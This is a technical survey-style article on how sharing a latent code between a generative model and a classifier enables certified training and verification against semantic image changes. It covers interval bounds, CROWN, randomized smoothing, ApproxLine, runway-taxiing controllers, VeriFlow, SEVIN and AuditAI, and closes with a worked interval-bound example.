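# Sharing a latent representation between a generative model and a classifier for certified training and verification

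## Classifiers, robustness proofs and generative models

Sharing a latent representation between a generative model and a classifier is a technique for proving that an image classifier keeps its answer when an image changes in a meaningful way, such as a head turning, a sky clouding over or a room getting darker. A generative model is a network that produces images from short vectors of numbers, called latent codes. In a good model, a small change to a code produces a slightly altered picture of the same thing. If the classifier takes these codes as its input, a simple region of codes can represent a range of altered pictures, and one proof over the region covers them all, provided the generative model depicts the change correctly. The technique joins two lines of research that developed separately, one on mathematical proofs about neural networks and one on image generation. Bharadhwaj,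 Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, combined them in AuditAI, a framework for auditors who must decide whether a trained model is fit for use.

### Specifications and verifiers

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A classifier can be accurate on ordinary test images and still fail on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to give a wrong class the highest score.

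To prove that no such image exists near x, one first has to say what "near" means. The perturbation set S(x) is the set of images that ought to get the same answer as x. Most research takes a ball, that is, all images within a distance ε of x. Under the ℓ∞ norm this means that no single pixel value moves by more than ε, and under the ℓ2 norm it limits the ordinary Euclidean distance. A specification is then a statement about the network's output for every input in the set. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, work with specifications that are linear in the scores:

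c · f(x′) + d ≤ 0 for every x′ in S(x)

Here c is a vector of weights and d is a number. For robustness, c has a 1 at some wrong class, a −1 at the true class and zeros elsewhere, and d is 0. The inequality then means that the wrong class never scores higher than the true one. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such inequalities for each image.

Checking such an inequality means finding the largest value of c · f(x′) + d over the set. The specification holds if this maximum is zero or less. An attack, which follows gradients to search for an x′ that violates the specification, gives only a lower bound on the maximum, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the specification holds. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small network and an image of a handwritten eight. An attack with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts found no misclassified image within ε = 0.1 of the original,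 but an exhaustive search found one that the network labelled a two.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false specification, and complete if, in addition, every failure to certify means that a real counterexample exists. An incomplete verifier computes an upper bound on the maximum instead of the maximum itself. If the bound is zero or less, the specification is proved. If it is positive, either the network fails somewhere in the set or the bound is too loose, and the verifier cannot determine which.

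Complete verification is NP-complete for the common ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z). In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain that, as a result, methods that scale to large networks give loose bounds. They also report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would.

In practice, the strongest tools use branch and bound, which starts with bounds that are quick to compute and splits the problem into smaller cases wherever those bounds are too loose to decide. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these tools, α,β-CROWN, took first place in the annual contest. The scoring reflects how much this community values soundness, with 10 points awarded for a correct answer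 and 150 deducted for a wrong one.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to get a sound upper bound. It encloses the input set in a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, and pushes the box through the network one layer at a time. For a layer that computes Wz + b, it is convenient to describe the box by its centre μ and its radius r, the half-width in each coordinate. The new box has

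μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and no bias, and both its inputs lie within 0.1 of 1. Then the new centre is 2 − 1 = 1, the new radius is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the unit's value lies between 0.7 and 1.3. A ReLU comes next, and because it never decreases, one simply applies it to the two ends of the interval. At the last layer, the upper limit of a wrong class's score minus the lower limit of the true class's score bounds the maximum. All of this costs about as much as running the network twice.

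The drawback of IBP is that its bounds are loose, because a box records the range of each unit but not how the units vary together. For example, if two hidden units both copy an input x between 1 and 3, and an output subtracts one from the other, the true output is always 0. IBP does not track that the two units are equal, so it returns an interval from −2 to 2. This slack accumulates over many layers.

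Linear bounds keep information that IBP loses. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each output between two linear functions of the input, whereas IBP bounds it between two numbers. Layers of the form Wz + b are already linear, so CROWN only has to approximate the activation functions. If a ReLU's incoming value z is certain to be either positive or negative, the ReLU is linear over that range and needs no approximation. If z can range from a negative l to a positive u, CROWN bounds the ReLU above by the line joining its end points, u(z − l)/(u − l), and below by a line αz with α between 0 and 1. It sets α to 1 when u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the gap between the lines small.

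The method then works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its linear bounds, until it reaches an expression a · x + k, where a is a vector and k is a number. The largest value of this expression over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is a · x₀ + k plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. In the example with two copied units, the copies of x cancel and CROWN returns exactly 0.

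Full CROWN needs such a backward pass for every hidden layer, which makes it too slow for training large networks. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed CROWN-IBP as a compromise. It uses IBP's intervals for the hidden layers and runs one linear backward pass from the class scores. Since there are usually few classes, this pass takes little compute.

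Each of these methods requires only a box or ball of vectors and the layers that come after it, so the vectors can be latent codes instead of images.

### Certified training

An ordinary network is hard to certify even when it is fairly robust, because the bounds grow so loose on the way through. The usual remedy is to train the network so that the bounds come out tight. Certified training does this by adding a worst-case term to the ordinary loss:

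loss = κ · ℓ(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ŝ, y)

Here y is the true class, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and κ sets the balance between the two terms. The vector ŝ holds the worst scores that the bounds permit, which are the lower limit for the true class and the upper limit for every other class. The second term is therefore an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the perturbation set, and minimising it pushes down the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training, the better-known alternative, uses an attack to find an x′ with high loss and trains on that. This minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is low.

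Certified training can easily go wrong at the start, when the intervals are very wide. Gowal and colleagues began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lowered κ to one half while raising ε to its target. With this schedule, IBP, the crudest of the bounds, beat more refined methods. Verified error is the share of test images for which the verifier fails to prove that the prediction stays correct over the whole perturbation set. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it fell from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05% at ε = 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it was still 93.87% at ε = 1/255.

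IBP's loose bounds apparently work so well because the network adapts to them. For a small network trained with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the CROWN-IBP paper reports a verified error of 10.68% using IBP's own bounds and 65.26% using CROWN, which is normally much tighter. Verified error therefore depends on both the network and the verifier, and a network that does badly with one verifier may still be robust.

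In 2019, CROWN-IBP cut IBP's verified error on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 55.88% to 46.03% at ε = 2/255. This only matched methods that train on linear bounds throughout, but at larger ε CROWN-IBP beat all its rivals by a noticeable margin. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four methods from different years and compared them across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Newer methods, which combine IBP with adversarial attacks, did best at ε = 2/255, but at 8/255 the methods from 2018 and 2019 still gave some of the best trade-offs. The comparison also found that the common practice of tuning on the test set had inflated published results.

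### Randomized smoothing

A different kind of certificate avoids looking inside the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and build a smoothed one from it. To classify x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x many times over, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction is then constant within an ℓ2 ball around x of radius

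R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and the top class wins 90% of the time with all the rest going to the runner-up, the radius is about 0.64. The formula is also the best possible: if one knows only p_A and p_B, no larger ball is safe.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them. In the 2019 experiments, it drew 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and then 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. A smoothing certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, unlike a certificate from bound propagation, which is absolute. Smoothing also certifies only the smoothed classifier, not the underlying network.

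The advantage of smoothing is that it scales. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, and Cohen and colleagues could certify full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other method could then do. At a radius of 0.5, they correctly classified and certified 49% of test images, taking 110 seconds per image. That radius is small, since the paper calculates that a radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels out of 255.

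### Why pixel balls fit semantic change badly

All the results so far concern balls in pixel space, which describe faint noise well but changes in what the picture shows poorly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues give the example of a face that turns five degrees away from the camera. They do not measure the effect, but simple arithmetic shows its size. When the head turns, its outline shifts by a few pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, with dark hair at 0.1 and a pale wall behind it at 0.9, every pixel that goes from hair to wall changes by 0.8. An ℓ∞ ball around the original image therefore needs a radius of at least 0.8 to include the turned face, about 25 times the 8/255 at which certified training is already difficult.

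Better training would not close that gap. A ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the flat grey image in which every pixel equals 0.5. A classifier whose prediction was constant over every such ball would therefore have to put every image in the same class as the grey one. The specification is wrong because it requires the same prediction for many images that have nothing to do with turning heads. The images of the turned face form a curve, with one image for each angle. The ball has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and most of the images in it show the original face under heavy noise.

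The mismatch also goes the other way. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that closeness in pixels is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a rotation people barely notice can be a large change in pixel distance, while removing a few important edges can be a small one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the original photograph, which still showed a goldfinch.

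They also tested an MNIST classifier with a proof of correct, constant predictions for 87% of test images within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They searched within that radius for images that people would read as a different digit. When they altered the images by hand, human labellers changed their answer in 88% of cases, and the classifier agreed with the labellers on only 12% of the altered images. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed a constant prediction over a region where the correct label varied.

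Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Their lemma applies to any replacement for the ℓp norms, including distances between latent codes. A latent ball may reflect similarity in meaning far better than a pixel ball does, but its images are not guaranteed to belong to one class.

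Some image changes can be described by a formula. *TSS* (2020) treats the rotation of a flat image as a function of the image and an angle, and certifies a classifier over a range of angles with a generalised form of smoothing. A head turning in depth is harder to describe, because the turn can reveal an ear that is not in the original photograph, and no function of the pixels and an angle can supply it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, observe that many real changes are virtually impossible to write down as equations, so they learn the set from data. Their perturbation set contains the images that a generator g produces from x as a latent code z ranges over a ball, S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}. The set is again defined by a ball, but in a latent space where directions can correspond to changes in the scene.

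### Three kinds of generative model

Using a latent space in this way requires up to two maps. The generator g, also called a decoder, turns a code into an image, and the encoder e turns an image x into a code, z = e(x). A classifier that works on codes needs the encoder to handle a photograph, and people need the generator to see what a region of codes depicts. How well the two maps fit together depends on the kind of model. One can test the fit by generating an image from a code, encoding that image, and checking whether the result matches the original code.

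A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains both maps together. Its encoder returns a small cloud of codes for each image, a normal distribution q(z | x) with a mean and a variance, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that cloud. Training maximises a lower limit on the log-probability of the data:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right, an average over codes drawn from q, rewards faithful reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. It pulls the clouds towards a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution. This matters for certification because it discourages gaps in the latent space and makes a ball of codes more likely to decode into plausible images. Wong and Kolter use a conditional VAE, in which every part also receives a second image, the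 unaltered original, so the code only has to represent the difference between the two. A VAE provides both an encoder and a generator, but encoding and then decoding an image recovers it only approximately, and simple VAEs tend to produce blurred images.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and a generator learns to make that task harder. GANs produced much sharper images than the VAEs of the same period, and researchers found directions in their latent spaces that change a face's pose or expression. The standard design has no encoder, so finding a code that reproduces a real photograph is a separate task, called GAN inversion. One can run an optimisation for each image, adjusting z until g(z) is close to x, or train a separate encoder to predict the code in one step, which is faster but usually less exact. A photograph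 may have no code that reproduces it, because the generator covers only some of all possible images. The classifier in AuditAI needs an encoder, so using a GAN there adds an inversion objective to the training loss.

A normalizing flow removes the inversion problem by design. It is a chain of invertible layers, so the generator is the encoder run backwards, every image has exactly one code, and e(g(z)) = z holds up to rounding error. The model can also compute an image's exact probability density from the density of its code and a factor for how much the encoder stretches or shrinks space around the image. However, an invertible map cannot discard anything, so the code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values. A ball of codes therefore has as many dimensions as a ball in pixel space, and a region meant to represent head turns must be limited to the few directions that turn the head.

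## Verifying a classifier through a generator placed before it

The simplest way to use a generative model in a proof leaves the classifier as it is. One feeds the generator's output into the classifier, which gives a single network f(g(z)) that maps a latent code z to class scores. The specification then becomes

c · f(g(z)) + d ≤ 0 for every z in Z

where Z is the latent region, the set of codes that stands for the change of interest. For a verifier, the generator is just a few more layers at the front, so interval bounds, linear bounds and branch and bound all still apply. A certificate covers every image that the generator can produce from Z.

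The main advantage of this arrangement is that the classifier does not need to be redesigned or retrained. It works for any classifier whose weights the verifier has access to, whereas AuditAI requires one that takes latent codes as input. An outside auditor can train a generator on independent data, attach it to the finished classifier and verify the same network that the developer will deploy. If a complete verifier finds a violation, it returns a latent code, which the generator turns into an image that people can inspect. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also certifies classifiers this way, with image changes expressed as directions in latent space. The drawback is that the verifier must also analyze the generator, which is often the larger of the two networks.

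### Segments between two images

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, gave the first demonstration on visible changes such as a turning head. They took a photograph of a face turned to one side, flipped it horizontally and encoded both versions, which gave two codes, e₁ and e₂. Their latent region is the segment between them:

e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) for α between 0 and 1

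The decoder turns the points along this segment into pictures of the head at intermediate angles. The classifier decided whether a face had each of 40 attributes, such as baldness or a moustache, from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. None of the attributes describes pose, so all 40 decisions should stay the same as the head turns.

Most fast verifiers fail on this task because they enclose the possible values at each layer in a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The pictures of the turning head form a curve in pixel space. Any convex set around that curve also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of its two ends, which looks like a double exposure. The detector may well misjudge that picture, and then the proof fails even if the detector is right about every real angle. Mirman and colleagues tried three convex methods, one on faces and two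 on handwritten digits, and none proved anything.

Their own verifier, ApproxLine, follows the curve instead. A layer of the form Wz + b maps a segment to another segment, and a ReLU bends it wherever a coordinate crosses zero. An exact method splits the segment at each bend and tracks every piece, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ApproxLine keeps the long pieces exact and encloses runs of short ones in boxes, which it propagates with interval arithmetic.

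In the paper's example, a layer with two units receives a chain of four segments that joins the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The segments carry 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the codes. The ReLU replaces negative coordinates with 0, which bends two of the segments in the middle and makes six pieces. The first five lie close together, so ApproxLine replaces them with one box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5), which carries 60% of the codes. The next layer's output is correct everywhere in the box but not everywhere on the remaining segment, so it is correct for at least 60% of the codes.

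ApproxLine can thus issue two kinds of certificate. A deterministic certificate proves that the classifier is right along the whole segment. A probabilistic one gives lower and upper bounds on the share of the segment where it is right, assuming all points are equally likely. These bounds hold with certainty, unlike those of randomized smoothing, because the method draws no samples.

The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the detector 24,676, for images of 64 by 64 pixels. On 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, ApproxLine took less than 30 seconds and bounded the average share of correct answers to within 0.002. The exact method often ran out of memory, and sampling often hit the 60-second limit. For the turning head, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 answers were correct at every angle, and the other eight did change at some angle. In a second test, the segment ran from a face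 without a moustache to the same face with one. Of the 40 attributes, 30 were provably constant, including "bald" and "young". The "no beard" answer stayed constant on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

Each test covers one photograph and a one-dimensional region, so these success rates show that such proofs are possible, but not how often they succeed in general. It is also unclear which network caused a failure. The decoder may have drawn stubble along with the moustache, in which case the detector was right to change its answer. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that one can trust the generator and test the detector, trust the detector and test the generator, or trust neither and check only that they agree. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) later presented the verifier as GenProve.

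### Why the bounds loosen

A latent region may have only a few dimensions. The generator expands it into thousands of pixel values that all vary together, and the classifier reduces these to a few scores. Interval bounds treat each pixel separately, so they don't capture this dependence at the image, where there are the most variables.

Suppose the code is a single number t between 0 and 1, and the generator gives 100 pixels the brightness t and another 100 the brightness 1 − t. If a unit in the classifier adds them all, the result is always 100, but interval bounds run from 0 to 200 because they let each pixel vary independently within its own range. The verifier is in effect checking a box in pixel space, which has the same problems as the pixel balls that the generator was supposed to replace.

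Linear bounds avoid this loss, but they lose precision at every ReLU that can be either on or off within the region, and there are many of these when the picture changes visibly across the region. In the face experiments, the decoder contains three quarters of the neurons that the verifier has to bound.

Splitting the latent region tightens the interval bounds. If t runs only from 0 to 0.5, the bounds for the sum shrink to the range from 50 to 150, and ten equal pieces would cut the width from 200 to 20 on each piece. This takes little computation in one dimension and is still feasible in three or four, but in eight dimensions, ten pieces per dimension make 100 million boxes.

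The generator's last layer is also hard to verify. It usually applies a sigmoid or tanh, S-shaped functions that keep pixel values within a fixed range, but many verifiers handle only piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* when they put learned perturbation sets like those of Wong and Kolter into the specification. Earlier verifiers enclosed each S-shaped function between straight lines once and could not continue if the enclosure was too loose. Wu and colleagues check the apparent counterexample that the loose enclosure allows against the true function. If it is spurious, their method tightens the enclosure around that point only and tries again, which keeps the problem from growing too fast.

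With this refinement, the verifier was more precise than existing ones on changes of scale, brightness, contrast and blur in MNIST digits, and on brightness and fog in CIFAR-10 photographs. Wu and colleagues also found that classifiers trained to withstand such shifts had much higher certified robustness to them. An auditor can therefore use the arrangement on any classifier, but is more likely to get a proof if the developer has trained it for these shifts. Comparing certified radii between images or generators requires care, because the conditional VAE rescales the latent ball for each image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, has a chapter on this work and others on training classifiers with learned models of natural variation.

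### A generator in place of a camera

A controller that steers from camera images is harder to verify, because each action changes what the camera records next. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and its heading error, θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The safety requirement, that the aircraft stays on the runway, is easy to state in terms of p and θ, but stating it in terms of images would require defining every image that looks like a runway from a given position.

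Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a conditional GAN, which takes p, θ and two latent variables and produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The latent variables account for differences between pictures taken from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. They trained the GAN on 10,000 flight simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Because the verifier could not handle the original convolutional generator, they trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. They then joined this network to the controller, which gave a combined network with four inputs instead of 128.

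The proof divides the possible values of p and θ into 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, the verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle that any latent code can cause. The equations of motion then give the cells that the aircraft might reach at the next step. A starting cell is safe if no chain of these steps leads off the runway. The latent code may change at every step, so the proof covers any sequence of generated images. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position across its width if the initial heading error is reasonably small. From headings within 10 degrees of straight, the aircraft also comes close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays close to it.

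These results hold only for generated images, so Katz and colleagues proposed a measure of how much the generator leaves out. For each training image, an optimiser finds the closest image that the generator can produce. Recall is the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen Euclidean distance. Turning one pixel from black to white corresponds to a distance of 1. The measure correctly flagged another generator that drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. For the generator used in the proof, the worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

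Recall is useful for choosing between generators, but high recall doesn't extend the proof to real images. A photograph at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest generated image is still outside the verified set, and the controller could fail on it. Including it would require adding a ball of pixel noise around every generated image, which the paper leaves to future work. Recall also depends on the reference images, here the training images, so it cannot reveal that a kind of weather was never in the data. Recall can also conflict with image quality. The generator drew flawed images near the edges of its latent space, so Katz and colleagues limited both latent variables to the range from −0.8 to 0.8 instead of −1 to 1. This removed 36% of the latent space, with little effect on recall.

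Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced the remaining looseness in this method to two causes. First, it bounds the steering and the aircraft's state separately and then combines the extremes. If the heading error lies between 0 and 2 degrees and the controller always corrects it exactly, the true error afterwards is 0, but adding the ranges of the error and the correction gives anything from −2 to 2 degrees. Second, it rounds the reachable states up to whole cells after every step, so the overestimate accumulates.

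They address the first problem with composition, which adds the equations of motion to the joined network so that the verifier tracks how steering depends on state. For the second, they use unrolling, which chains several copies of the whole loop into one large network and rounds only at the end. In the taxiing problem, the number of cells the aircraft might still occupy in the long run fell from 661 with the older method to 383 with composition, and to 240 when they also unrolled two steps. The second step raised the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955.

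Cai and colleagues also verified an emergency braking system with 32-by-32-pixel images. With a convolutional controller that acted 20 times a second, composition alone could not prove any of 10,000 cells safe, even those where the obstacle was distant and the car was barely moving. Unrolling three steps proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 others, which left 3,868 undecided. When the controller acted only five times a second, it was slightly less safe in simulation, but the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5% because there was less rounding. So a low rate of certified cells can reflect the verifier's limits more than the controller's.

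The braking proofs cover very little variation in appearance. The generator's four latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, but the verification limits each to within 0.01 of zero. A randomly drawn code has about four chances in a billion of falling in that region. The experiment shows that verifiers can now analyze convolutional and even transformer layers in a control loop, though the transformer version took up to 3,609 hours of computing. It provides little evidence about how the brakes would perform when the obstacle or the road looks different.

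### Regions made of typical images

The latent regions so far start from particular images or aircraft positions. One can also ask whether a classifier behaves well on every typical image of a class. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) designed a normalizing flow for this purpose in *VeriFlow*. They count an image as typical if its probability density exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the images above it make up a share q of the distribution. The set of these images is called the upper density level set of probability q.

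In most generative models this set has a complicated shape. VeriFlow makes it simple by using layers that never change volumes unevenly. Its main building block, additive coupling, divides the input into two parts, u and v, and computes

u′ = u and v′ = v + m(u)

where m is a ReLU network. To invert the layer, one subtracts m(u) again. The layer shifts v by an amount that depends on u, but it doesn't stretch or shrink space, so the density of an image equals the density of its code times a constant. The most probable images therefore come from the most probable codes. If the density of a code depends only on its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and falls as the norm grows, then the level set is exactly an ℓ1 ball of codes around the origin. All the layers are piecewise linear as well, which suits exact verifiers.

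The radius of the ball is the value that the norm stays below with probability q. For 100 independent Laplace variables of scale 1, the radius is about 78 for q = 1% and about 100 for q = 50%, so a ball that looks large can still leave out nearly all of the distribution.

Abu Zaid and colleagues trained separate flows for individual MNIST digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, and attached simple classifiers. They searched for images that a classifier assigns to a given digit with low confidence. The verifier returned noise without the flow, but recognisable sevens and eights when they limited the search to the top 1% of codes. A developer can learn much more about the classifier's weaknesses from these digits than from noise.

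Proofs were harder to get than counterexamples. ERAN, their faster verifier, does not accept an ℓ1 ball as input, so they certified only part of the 1% set. For that part, verification time grew linearly with the classifier's depth, up to 15 layers. When they enlarged the region, Marabou, their exact verifier, reached the 200-second limit on a region that ERAN proved safe in 20 milliseconds. The region also has 100 dimensions, one for each pixel, so it offers none of the savings of a short code.

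Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, returned to short codes with SEVIN. They trained a VAE with eight latent variables on 80 by 64 pixel road images from a driving simulator and grouped the codes by steering action. The latent region for each group is a convex polytope, the smallest convex set that contains a sample of the group's codes. A typical specification requires every code in the left-turn polytope to produce a steering value of zero or less. They joined the decoder to two existing controllers, one based on a small Nvidia network and the other on the larger ResNet18, and ran α,β-CROWN on the combined networks.

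On clean images, both controllers satisfied all five specifications, and each proof took less than a second. When brightness varied between 80% and 120% of normal, the Nvidia network failed one specification, on moderate steering in the positive direction, while ResNet18 passed all five. ResNet18 failed two when the range widened to 50% to 150%. An auditor might want this kind of comparison between controllers, and it required no change to either one.

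What these proofs establish depends on whether every code in a polytope decodes to an image of the right kind of road. Parameshwaran and Wang give a lemma that every code does, but its proof largely assumes the conclusion. A point between two left-turn codes could decode to a straight road, and the specification would then require the wrong action. Their formal definition also uses the controller's own output to select the images for each polytope. A proof then shows that the controller is consistent between images it already treats alike, which is weaker than showing that it steers correctly.

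The reported speedup compares proofs of different statements. Verifying the controllers directly on pixels took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds per specification, almost ten times as long as SEVIN. Those direct runs covered ranges of pixel values, whereas SEVIN covered images decoded from a polytope.

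## One encoder shared by the generator and the classifier

When a classifier takes a generator's images as input, the bounds loosen in pixel space. AuditAI avoids this by giving the classifier the latent code directly, so the proof starts at the code and doesn't pass through an image. Bharadhwaj and colleagues presented the framework as a poster at a 2021 workshop on socially responsible machine learning.

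The intended production process involves three parties. A designer trains a model, and an auditor checks it against a list of specifications and sends it back if it fails. An end-user then receives the approved model, with a sheet listing the range of conditions the proofs cover. The specifications therefore have to make sense to someone who knows where the model will be used but not how the network works.

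### Unit tests

In software engineering, a unit test checks one small part of a program's behaviour. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the term for a specification about one kind of change in an image. Unit test i requires that

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x with eᵢ(x) in Sᵢ, where y = f(x)

Here f is the classifier and eᵢ measures the property that varies, such as head angle. Sᵢ is the range of values to test, and F is a function that is zero or less when the output is acceptable.

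The paper's example is a glasses detector that outputs a negative number for a face with glasses and a positive number for a face without. The range Sᵢ contains all head angles of less than 30 degrees, and F(x, y) = −f(x) · f(x₀), where x₀ is the same face seen from the front. If the output is −2 for the frontal view and −0.5 for a turned view, F is −1 and the turned view passes. If the output for the turned view is +0.5, F is +1 and the test fails. This version only requires the answer to stay constant, so a detector that misses the glasses at every angle would also pass. For training and verification, the paper instead compares the true class with the other classes, which requires the answer to be correct as well as constant.

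An end-user is more likely to ask for something like 95% accuracy at all angles up to some limit. The inequality covers one face at a time, so a claim about accuracy requires counting how many images in a large test set have a proof. Their share is a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy on that test set, and the remaining share is the verified error.

The paper begins with an idealised auditor who has a perfect angle-measuring encoder eᵢ and a matching generator that can redraw any face at any angle. The auditor propagates interval bounds for a narrow range of angles through the generator and the classifier, then widens the range until the proof fails. Generators with such exact control are rarely available. The loose bounds in pixel space could also make the proof fail at angles too small to be useful, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues give a limit of one degree as an example.

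### Bounds through the task head only

Their solution is to build the classifier and the generative model around a single encoder e:

classifier: x → z = e(x) → f_d(z), the class scores

generative model: x → z = e(x) → g(z), an image

The two models share every layer up to the code z and then separate. The full classifier is f(x) = f_d(e(x)), where the task head f_d turns a code into class scores. The generator's images show people what a code represents, but the classifier does not take them as input. Training the generator to produce them ties the codes to visible features of the image.

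To run a unit test on a photograph x₀, the auditor first computes its code, z₀ = e(x₀). The auditor then picks the coordinate that represents the change of interest, such as pose, and lets it vary by up to ε on either side of its value in z₀ while holding the others fixed. The verifier propagates this interval through f_d and checks whether the true class keeps the highest score in the worst case.

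The region can also be an ℓ2 ball over several coordinates. Each first-layer value then changes by at most ε times the Euclidean length of the unit's weights on those coordinates. For example, a unit with weights 3 and 4 on two varying coordinates changes by at most 0.5 when ε is 0.1, whereas a box of the same radius would allow 0.7. After the first layer, the method continues with ordinary interval bounds. If a change such as a smile corresponds to a direction v that mixes many coordinates, the region is the segment z₀ + tv for t between −ε and ε. This is just as easy to handle because the first layer is linear in t.

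This arrangement removes most of the work because the encoder runs on one photograph rather than on a set, so its size has no effect on the bounds, and the generator doesn't run at all. The S-shaped functions in a generator's last layer, which Robey calls a fundamental technical challenge for verifying a generator and classifier together, no longer matter. However, the certificate applies to codes, and what it implies for photographs depends on the encoder and generator.

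Even when verification doesn't involve pixels, the number of latent coordinates affects how much can be proved. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) measured this effect in systems that transmit latent codes instead of the full data. The more successful of two verifiers proved 50% of the properties with 16-dimensional codes, but only 13 properties with 32 dimensions and one with 64. An attack found 106 violations with 16 dimensions and 91 with 64, so the larger models were, if anything, slightly harder to break. The loss of proofs therefore seems to reflect looser bounds more than weaker models. A test that varies only pose is much easier in this respect than one that varies the whole code.

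### A worked example

Consider a task head that detects glasses from a code with two coordinates, z₁ for pose and z₂ for glasses. For one photograph, the encoder returns the code (0.2, 1.0). The head has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂ − z₁)

The score for "glasses" is h₁ + h₂ and the score for "no glasses" is always 1, so the margin between them is h₁ + h₂ − 1. For this photograph, the hidden units h₁ and h₂ are 1.2 and 0.8, so the margin is 1 and the head correctly predicts glasses. The unit test requires the margin to stay positive when pose varies by up to ε.

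At ε = 0.4, pose runs from −0.2 to 0.6. This puts h₁ between 0.8 and 1.6 and h₂ between 0.4 and 1.2. IBP adds the two lower limits and proves a margin of at least 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the photograph passes. At ε = 0.6, the lower limits drop to 0.6 and 0.2, and the bound becomes −0.2, so the proof fails.

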